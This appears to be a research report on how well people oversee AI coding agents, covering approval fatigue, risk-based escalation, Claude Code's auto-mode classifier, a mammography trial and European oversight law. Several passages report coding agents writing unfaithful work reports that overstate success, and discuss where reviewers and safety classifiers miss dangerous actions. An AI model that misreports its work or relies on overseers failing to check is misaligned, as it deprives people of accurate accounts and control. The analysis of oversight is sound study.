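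Routine approval is partly rational, because a review is worthwhile only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the share of errors the review catches and the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $2 and catches half of the errors. If a mistake would lose $20, the review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 20%. If a mistake would lose $5,000, that threshold falls to 0.08%. A reviewer needs to see 14 good actions in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 20%, but about 3,700 to be equally confident that it is below 0.08%. An afternoon of harmless prompts may therefore justify relaxing about $20 mistakes while being far too little evidence to relax about $5,000 ones.

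Reviewers also learn from biased experience, because they know only about the errors they noticed or heard about later. In the running example, a reviewer who catches 10 of the 20 bad actions sees an error rate of 1%, while one who catches a single bad action sees 0.1%. The less a reviewer checks, the safer the agent appears, unless someone traces later damage back to the approval.

A reviewer who is learning from experience should check each kind of request according to its record, and should check more after a known failure, as participants seemed to do in Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment. Signal detection can also help show whether reviewers are still looking. If they are, but want more evidence before they object, their criterion rises while d′, the measure of skill, stays about the same. If they have stopped looking, d′ falls because they can no longer tell good actions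 from bad.

### More cases in the same time

If the agent in the example doubled its output to 2,000 actions a day, the reviewer's average time per action would drop from 7.2 seconds to 3.6. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code. Half said agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

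*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard synthesis of older research on this problem. It covers automation bias and **complacency**, which means checking an automated system too little. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most people who use agents are in this situation, since they usually delegate a task so they can do something else.

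Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't overcome it. They found automation bias in both groups too, and in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. They explain both problems largely by where people direct their attention. If that is right, warning reviewers that the machine can fail won't help much, because it doesn't give them any more attention.

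The survey by Wu and colleagues similarly found that 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Changing the work itself has been more effective. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, giving control back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency.

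If workload is the cause, the same person should spend less time per case on busy days than on quiet ones, whatever the prompts look like. Review time may also stop depending on the case. A reviewer who spends no longer on a 400-line change than on a 10-line change is probably fitting the review to the time available.

### Delay is visible and a prevented error isn't

Colleagues notice within the hour when a reviewer holds up a release, but they have nothing to notice when a reviewer stops a bad action, because the harm never happens. An error that gets through may surface weeks later in another team's work.

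For a reviewer who will bear only a share s of any loss, the formula for a worthwhile review becomes p × q × s × L > c. In the earlier example, a $2 review saved the organisation $50. But a reviewer who feels the whole $2 as delay, and expects to bear less than 4% of any loss, is better off clicking "approve" without reviewing.

Some developers say they review less carefully when short of time. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. Developers don't necessarily review more closely when the stakes are high for other people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of seven kinds of action.

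If incentives are the cause, reviews should get shorter before a deadline, differ between teams with different targets, and change quickly when management changes a target. For example, if Cigna had stopped sending its doctors monthly scorecards of their speed and their reviews had immediately become longer, habituation would have been a poor explanation for the earlier short reviews.

### The agent's own account

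A reviewer with time and motivation may still have little to check besides the agent's own report of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with records of the agents' actions. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. In a separate set of claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent said its change would create any missing database tables, but the new code discarded every instruction for creating them. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

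A well-written report can also discourage people from looking further. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes a participant who gave up on a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. Some of the faults in that study, including a fix that silently switched off the checks on users' input, did not show up in a working demonstration. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code found them.

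Reading the code isn't enough either, because an agent can read a password or delete a file without leaving any trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

To test whether reviewers miss errors because they lack information, an organisation could plant the same error in two versions of a review task, one where the agent's summary mentions it and one where it doesn't. If reviewers catch the error only when the summary mentions it, however long they take, they need better access to the evidence more than reminders to concentrate.

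### Skill that fades or never forms

Bainbridge argued that operators lose skills they don't use. With coding agents, people may also fail to learn the particular work they are supposed to check. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which agents helped people complete a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the advantage disappeared when they had to extend the program without the agent. The participants were students, so experienced developers may lose less. But 12 of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often agents ask for input, worried that their understanding of their own code was eroding.

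This cause works slowly, so the catch rate should decline over months and stay low after a holiday, even when the reviewer has plenty of time. The decline should also appear when the reviewer does the job without the agent, which we would not expect from any of the other causes.

### How developers decide what to read

Developers review some requests more carefully than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. Interviewees relaxed when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do little damage. A good risk score would make roughly the same distinctions. But about a third said they skim requests, and a fifth said they approve by default. These figures are all self-reported. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly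 dangerous command, which suggests that people may overestimate how reliably they notice the requests they mean to read.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. How closely the developers read the agent's code depended on what the code was for. One who worked on a large shared system approved every line, because colleagues would need to know exactly how it worked. Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "just run wild".

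When there was too much to read, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and file names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". The first three can save a lot of time at modest risk if the plan, tests or summary are good. The fourth is harder to defend, because it reduces checking where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it.

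Some developers check less on principle. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if people took full responsibility for good tests, nobody would need to look at the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of code review, and that people should review only high-stakes code, such as security-critical code in regulated systems. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes a precedent. Programmers once checked the machine instructions that compilers produced from their code. As that became impractical, they moved to test suites and eventually to compilers mathematically proven correct.

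Compilers show that people can stop reading something and still have good reason to trust it. But a programming language has exact rules, so there is a definite answer to whether a compiler translated a program correctly. A request such as "clean up the old files" has no such rules, so someone still has to judge whether the agent deleted the right ones. Reduced checking is easiest to defend when another check replaces it, as when a developer relies on good tests instead of reading the code. A developer who stops reading because of a deadline has dropped the check without replacing it.

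### Does agent design make reviewers worse?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems come from how companies build and deploy agents, and that using agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, an effect they describe as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals and also act as safety inspectors, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can follow. People respond by approving quickly, which gives them less practice at judging the work and makes them less able to judge the next request.

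Routine approval can reinforce itself through training. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals such as user approval. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training treats each approval as success, later agents will produce more summaries of that kind. This would make careful review even less likely, though no developer intended it.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility but do not measure it in an agent. Part of it could plausibly occur in existing products. Some permission systems use past decisions to determine when to ask again, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that treated those approvals as a preference would stop asking about actions the person had been approving without reading.

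The proposed remedies address most of the causes above:

| Cause | Remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Habituation and fatigue | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and questions at high-stakes moments, such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind |
| Workload | Reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment, grouping related actions into one review, automatic checks for the rest |
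| Incentives | Dropping output targets that discourage scrutiny, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approval |
| Missing information | Comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions |
| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI, and retraining |

They also recommend training people to read AI output sceptically and to recognise when their own attention is slipping. Parasuraman and Manzey's work suggests that training alone would help little. Breaks and rotation look more promising because they don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. Added questions would have to be rare, because ten seconds of extra thought on each of the 1,000 daily actions would take 2.8 hours, more than the reviewer's whole allotment.

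Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. This difference might make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. Usage data could help settle whether experienced users have adapted.

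### Or has attention moved somewhere else?

Anthropic believes experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and interrupting. If so, a 97% approval rate at the prompt is a poor measure of their oversight, which now happens outside the prompt.

Some of developers' attention seems to have moved, mostly into planning. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers on their own projects and then studied discussions on Reddit. They found that developers put more effort into the plan, gave some of the checking to other agents, and turned corrections they kept repeating into standing instructions. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also planned carefully, but rarely watched an agent while it worked. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so there may have been little to watch. In Salerno and colleagues'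 survey, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 40% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

The results from Wu and colleagues are harder to fit with this reading. If people were moving their attention elsewhere, those who gave agents more freedom should have taken other precautions to compensate. But they approved more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code were also about as likely as the rest to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% versus 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't show how any individual changed with experience.

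Better evidence would come from following the same people over time and looking for these differences:

| What to observe | If attention has moved | If attention has faded |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | People approve more of them at the prompt but stop them at another stage before they do harm | People stop fewer of them overall |
| Interruptions | They come soon after the agent goes wrong | They are mostly about speed, or come too late |
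| Plans | People keep making specific changes | People approve plans as quickly as prompts |
| Irreversible actions | People still examine them beforehand | People approve them like everything else |

Planted errors are the most direct of these tests. Suppose two reviewers in the running example each stop one of the 20 bad actions at the prompt and interrupt the agent 12 times a day. The first interrupts to stop 12 more bad actions before they do harm, and the second interrupts because the agent is slow. Their approval and interruption rates could be identical, but the first stops 13 of the 20 bad actions and the second stops one. The test should score irreversible actions separately, because even a reviewer who is watching closely can't interrupt a command that deletes a database in under a second.

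## Does sending people fewer, better-chosen cases improve results?

If people learn to click "approve" because most prompts are harmless, the obvious remedy is to ask them about fewer actions. Some bad actions will then go ahead without anyone seeing them, so whether results improve depends mostly on how much better people review when they have less to review.

### The break-even catch rate

Suppose the reviewer in the running example looks at all 1,000 actions and catches 13.6% of the 20 bad ones, the same share as the paid testers in Anthropic's trial. That stops 2.7 bad actions. Now suppose the reviewer sees only 60 actions picked out by a risk score, 16 of them bad, and the other 940 go ahead without review. The reviewer can now stop at most 16 bad actions, but will stop more than before by catching over 17% of them, and would stop 8 by catching half.

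In general, filtering stops more bad actions if

escalation recall × catch rate on the escalated cases > catch rate when reviewing everything

The 17% looks easy to reach. The reviewer now has 120 seconds per action instead of 7.2. More than a quarter of the actions are bad, up from one in fifty, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common, though they also raise more false alarms. The reviewer also sees 60 prompts instead of 1,000, which matters because Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 prompts. At those rates, someone who reviewed all 1,000 actions would stop 1.1 of the 20 bad ones, while someone who reviewed the 60 would stop 2.4 of the 16 bad ones among them, even if they read each prompt no more carefully.

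The same formula shows when a filter does harm. If its recall is 10%, as with the broad allow-rules described earlier, only two bad actions reach the reviewer, who therefore can't catch 2.7, however careful they are. A reviewer who already catches more than 80% of all bad actions will catch fewer with a filter that has 80% recall. So filtering helps most where review has already become routine approval.

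### Turan's tiring reviewer

Turan simulated a reviewer whose reliability depends on how many cases they have already seen:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of cases so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of cases they can handle before they start to tire. With C = 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 cases, and then r falls by two percentage points with each further case. It is 90% at the 30th case, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

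Turan put this reviewer behind the guard described earlier and ran the 125 hand-labelled actions through both, varying how many the guard escalated. A dangerous action could get through because the guard didn't escalate it or because the tired reviewer approved it. With C = 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything.

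| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including the 0.02, the 0.2 and the straight-line decline, without fitting it to real reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. A fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

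64% isn't a target for anyone else either, because two thirds of the actions in this set were dangerous. In the running example, 64% would mean 640 reviews, and the simulated reviewer would do nearly all of them at the 20% floor. If the bad actions came evenly through the day, then by the same formula the reviewer would stop 4.7 of the 20 bad actions when reviewing everything, and 12.6 of the 16 among the chosen 60 when reviewing only those.

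The extra reviews do harm in this model only because actions arrive in a mixed order, so reviewing harmless ones tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones appear. If the reviewer could take the riskiest actions first, reviewing the rest afterwards would still catch a few more dangerous ones, and the only downside would be the extra time. Someone who approves an agent's actions as it works can't reorder them, but a ranked queue may be better than a cut-off for someone who reviews a finished day's work.

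### How fast do people tire?

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, FALCON, decides whether an AI classifier or a person should label each image in a long series. It tracks how many images the person has labelled and learns by trial and error when to give them the next one, within a set limit on their share of the work. The simulated person's performance improves at first, peaks and then declines along an S-shaped curve. A hard image might therefore go to the person early in a session but to the AI later.

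In simulations, FALCON, which keeps track of fatigue, beat four methods that assume an expert's performance stays constant. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by its average accuracy across different divisions of labour. On one set of everyday photographs, when the methods had trained on the fatigue pattern they would face, FALCON led the next best method by 0.8 points if the person hardly tired, 3.8 points if they tired at what the researchers considered a normal rate, and 5 points if they tired quickly.

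The only human fatigue data in the study is a curve from a 1997 experiment on reading mammograms, in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Zhang and colleagues gave their simulated expert that curve, and FALCON still did best. But the decline is far gentler than Turan's, and it would change Turan's conclusion. If reliability fell steadily from 78% to 66% over the first 100 actions and then stayed there, reviewing all 125 actions would stop about 59 of the 83 dangerous ones. Reviewing 80 would stop about the same number only if a perfect guard sent nothing but dangerous actions, so with a realistic guard, escalating everything would stop more.

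The fatigue argument therefore depends on whether people who approve agents' actions tire like those radiologists or like Turan's reviewer. The radiologists were only reading mammograms, but most people answer permission prompts in the middle of something else, so their performance probably declines faster than the radiologists' did. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers also suggests this.

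Limited time matters even if nobody tires. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, start from the observation that a system which sends each case to whoever is likeliest to get it right may send every case to the same star analyst. Their method, DeCCaF, works in three steps:

1. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about each case.
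2. A second model estimates how likely each person is to be right about it, from past records in which only one person decided each case.
3. A solver assigns the whole batch at once, keeping everyone within their daily limit and the expected cost of mistakes as low as it can.

In tests with nine synthetic fraud analysts reviewing alerts about possibly fraudulent bank-account applications, DeCCaF cut the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Alves and colleagues fixed the AI's share at about a tenth of the alerts, so the reduction came from matching cases to people better. The test can't show whether people should have had fewer cases.

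### How much review does a system need?

READY, a testing framework from the company Scale AI, measures how much human review an AI system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried it on 16 systems and 750 audits of patient records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score, and any answer below a threshold would go to a person. If c is the share of answers that go ahead without review, a is their accuracy and h is the reviewer's success rate, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

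c × a + (1 − c) × h

Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if reliability was at least 76% with 95% confidence.

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. But a person had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. With that much review, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability was 85.6%. Reviewing the same number of answers at random would have given roughly 78%, so choosing the cases well added about 8 points, compared with only about 3 points for GPT-5.4.

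The ten-point gap in review is less exact than it looks, because a system that reports only a few levels of confidence has few possible thresholds and may have to send people far more cases than the target requires. Chatrath and colleagues point to two other systems with identical accuracy, but the one with better confidence scores needed people to review 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for the other.

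Nobody reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues also had to assume how accurate reviewers would be. They set this at 90%, however many cases reviewers received. The AI's unreviewed answers were always less accurate than that, so more review always helps in READY. More review eventually hurts in Turan's simulation because it makes different assumptions about reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues also calculated what share of the escalated cases reviewers would have to resolve for each model to still pass. The share was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An organisation could test its own reviewers against a figure like this by giving them escalated cases with known answers.

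### When Claude Code stopped asking

A much larger change has already happened in practice. Since August 2026, auto mode's classifier has replaced the user's approval by default in Claude Code. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user for permission. Auto mode also suspends allow-rules broad enough to let any program run, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

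To see how this worked in ordinary use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

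Anthropic doesn't report how often the pipeline flagged each kind of session, and a difference in those rates could distort the comparison. For example, each mode could have had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode was no safer. There is no particular reason to think flagging was this uneven, but the published figures can't rule it out.

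Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode was still optional. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But the figures could also understate auto mode's advantage per action, because auto mode lets Claude run for longer, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong.

Some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that nobody saw, since about half of active command-line users had allow-rules for shell commands. And if the grading model tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it would undercount the harm that the classifier let through.

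Anthropic could have settled much of this by making auto mode the default for a random half of users first, then comparing harm across all sessions in the two halves. The existing comparison is moderate evidence that automated checking does no worse than the human approval it replaced. It is weaker evidence that sending people fewer, better-chosen cases improves results, because auto mode mostly removes people from the checking instead of focusing their attention on the remaining cases.

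### One radiologist or two

The best test of concentrating attention on selected cases comes from Swedish breast screening. Sánchez counts screening mammography among the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps diagnosis. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to Springer Medicine, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

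The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a saving of 45%, close to the 44.2% that the trial measured. Screening still found more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Another review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, gives the ratio of the detection rates as 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

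A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
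|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 11 fewer missed cancers with AI support, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41), although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to show that AI support was not much worse, which the researchers had defined as a rate of interval cancers no more than 20% higher. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside that limit.

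The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it may not mean that patients did better. Going by the detection rates, screening found roughly 340 cancers in the AI group and 264 in the other, about 75 more, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, it would have had about 37 fewer. So at least half of the extra cancers probably wouldn't otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for some cancers that would never have caused trouble, and only longer follow-up can show which.

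The result is still impressive as evidence about human attention, because radiologists did little more than half of the reading and the outcomes were about as good or better. But the trial can't show how much of this came from assigning the second reader by risk, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on the images. A third group, with second readers assigned by risk but no AI marks, would have separated the two effects.

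MASAI also shifted attention only mildly. If every cancer had been in the top-scoring tenth, those cases would have had 2 readings each against an average of 1.1, for a lift of 1.8. In the running example, the 60 chosen actions give a lift of 13, but the other 940 get no reader. MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second reading of low-risk cases, but it didn't test dropping the first reading too.

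### The cases that nobody sees

The main objection to filtering what agents do is that nobody reviews the bad actions the filter misses. In the running example, the risk score misses 4 of the 20 bad actions. The loss is smaller when reviewers are worse at catching the bad actions they see. If reviewers catch 13.6% of them, reviewing everything would have stopped an average of about 0.5 of those 4. If they catch 85%, it would have stopped more than 3.

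Willison raises a similar objection, that auto mode's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. In the running example, that would be about two bad actions a day. Bringing back the prompts would stop few of them, since people in the trial stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Willison would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That protects against a missed case whether or not anyone notices it, but it also prevents useful work that needs such access, such as work on the customer database.

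A filter's recall also depends on the information it uses. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Some part of the system flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs, so an organisation that relied on its agents for warnings would have had none for the rest. But in 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, which a separate checker could have found. Because the study covered only failures, it can't show how many false alarms such a checker would raise on successful runs.

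A filter that examines only the final, dangerous-looking step may also send a person the right case too late for them to see what went wrong. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through a run, long before its effects showed.

### Loss of practice

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each of 60 actions a day, 16 of them bad, probably learns more than one who clicks through 1,000, although Bainbridge's argument suggests that seeing fewer cases might erode reviewers' skill. But a reviewer who sees only what the filter picks has less chance to learn what normal work looks like, or to notice that the filter has stopped picking the right cases.

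MASAI provides little reassurance on this point. It wasn't designed to detect a slow loss of skill among radiologists, because the researchers randomly assigned women, not radiologists, and recruited them over 20 months. One simple precaution is to mix some unflagged cases into the queue. Ten a day would take the reviewer in the example 20 minutes and, over many days, would also help show what the filter misses.

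### Who supplied the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell related products or services. Anthropic sells Claude Code, Scale AI sells evaluation services, and Alves and colleagues work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. The fatigue simulations come from Turan, an independent researcher, and from Zhang and colleagues at the University of Surrey. Swedish cancer organisations and the government funded MASAI.

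Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and reporting which ones the classifier missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks make it less likely that Anthropic simply tuned the classifier to a known test. But Apollo tested only the classifier, so its results can't show whether people do better with fewer cases.

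Independent researchers could test directly whether filtering the queue improves results, which nobody seems to have done for AI agents. They would randomly assign reviewers to a full or filtered queue, plant one error per reviewer, and count the error as missed if the filter never escalated it. They would also record how many good actions each group blocked. Suppose reviewers with the full queue catch 13.6% of the planted errors and those with the filtered queue catch 40%, because the filter escalates 80% of the errors and reviewers catch half of those. About 40 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If reviewers with the filtered queue catch only a quarter of the errors they see, they catch 20% of all planted errors, and the test would need more than 500 people per group.

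## Which measures should an organisation keep, and what do laws require?

Several European laws require a person to oversee automated decisions or take part in them. None of the laws below requires an organisation to measure how well that person does the job, so organisations that want to know must choose their own measures.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its two articles on human oversight, Articles 14 and 26, apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent would not qualify as high-risk.

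Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the official wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying" on its output. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

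The EU AI Act makes providers declare how accurate their systems are, but it doesn't require anyone to declare how accurate the people overseeing them are. The only numerical requirement in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, but they could meet this requirement without paying attention.

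Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments, and none rewords either article. One amendment softens a related duty. Organisations must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

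Technical standards could eventually specify what effective oversight involves, and under the Act a system built to an official standard is presumed to comply. But the standards are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Sterz and colleagues point out that in a dispute, courts would still have to decide whether oversight was effective. A deployer with a measured catch rate would then have better evidence than one with only training certificates.

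### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. With a few exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation can therefore avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, so it matters what counts as taking part.

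*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys oversight rules and quotes two regulators on this question. A group of European data protection authorities wrote that the oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's regulator wrote that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave banks a score for each loan applicant, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

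A lender could measure how strongly it relies on a score by having loan officers decide a sample of applications before they see the score, then counting how often they change their minds. A high rate of agreement between the officers and the score isn't conclusive evidence of reliance. The judgment doesn't require lenders to run such a test or specify how much reliance is too much.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). The Act lets organisations automate more decisions than before, as long as those affected can contest the result and have a person review it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts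 as meaningful, but the Act doesn't require anyone to measure human involvement.

### Do oversight rules protect anyone?

Green argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. His survey covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement. None requires an agency to test how well people work with an algorithm before the agency adopts it.

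Green first objects that people mostly can't do what the rules expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same score.

The second objection is that the rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to the people who operate them. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed the investigators for sloppy work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

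Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and then get public approval. Until an agency has that evidence, Green argues, it should assume that oversight doesn't work.

Sterz and colleagues cite this criticism but warn against rejecting human oversight altogether. They argue that oversight can work if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They find the first three reflected in the AI Act. For instance, the power to override and stop a system corresponds to causal power, and understanding the system's limits corresponds to epistemic access. The Act hardly addresses the fourth, which is whether the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

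Their account also offers an answer to Green's point about blame. They argue that someone is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they meet the first three conditions. A reviewer with 7.2 seconds per action can't know enough about each action, so an employer who sets that pace can't fairly blame the reviewer for what they miss.

Stating the four conditions doesn't show that any real reviewer meets them, so Green seems right to demand evidence. But the evidence is less one-sided than Green's conclusion suggests. In the Allegheny County study, which Green acknowledges, hotline staff corrected many of a tool's errors. One of Green's arguments would hold even if reviewers caught every error. If a system is unjust even when it is accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition, good review only makes it easier to defend, so no measure of attention can tell an organisation whether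 to use it at all.

### Seven conditions and how to check them

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to audit oversight in software security. It lists seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator. Most of the indicators would reveal a different kind of failure:

| Condition | Indicator | Failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults caught when working without AI | Skill has faded or never formed |
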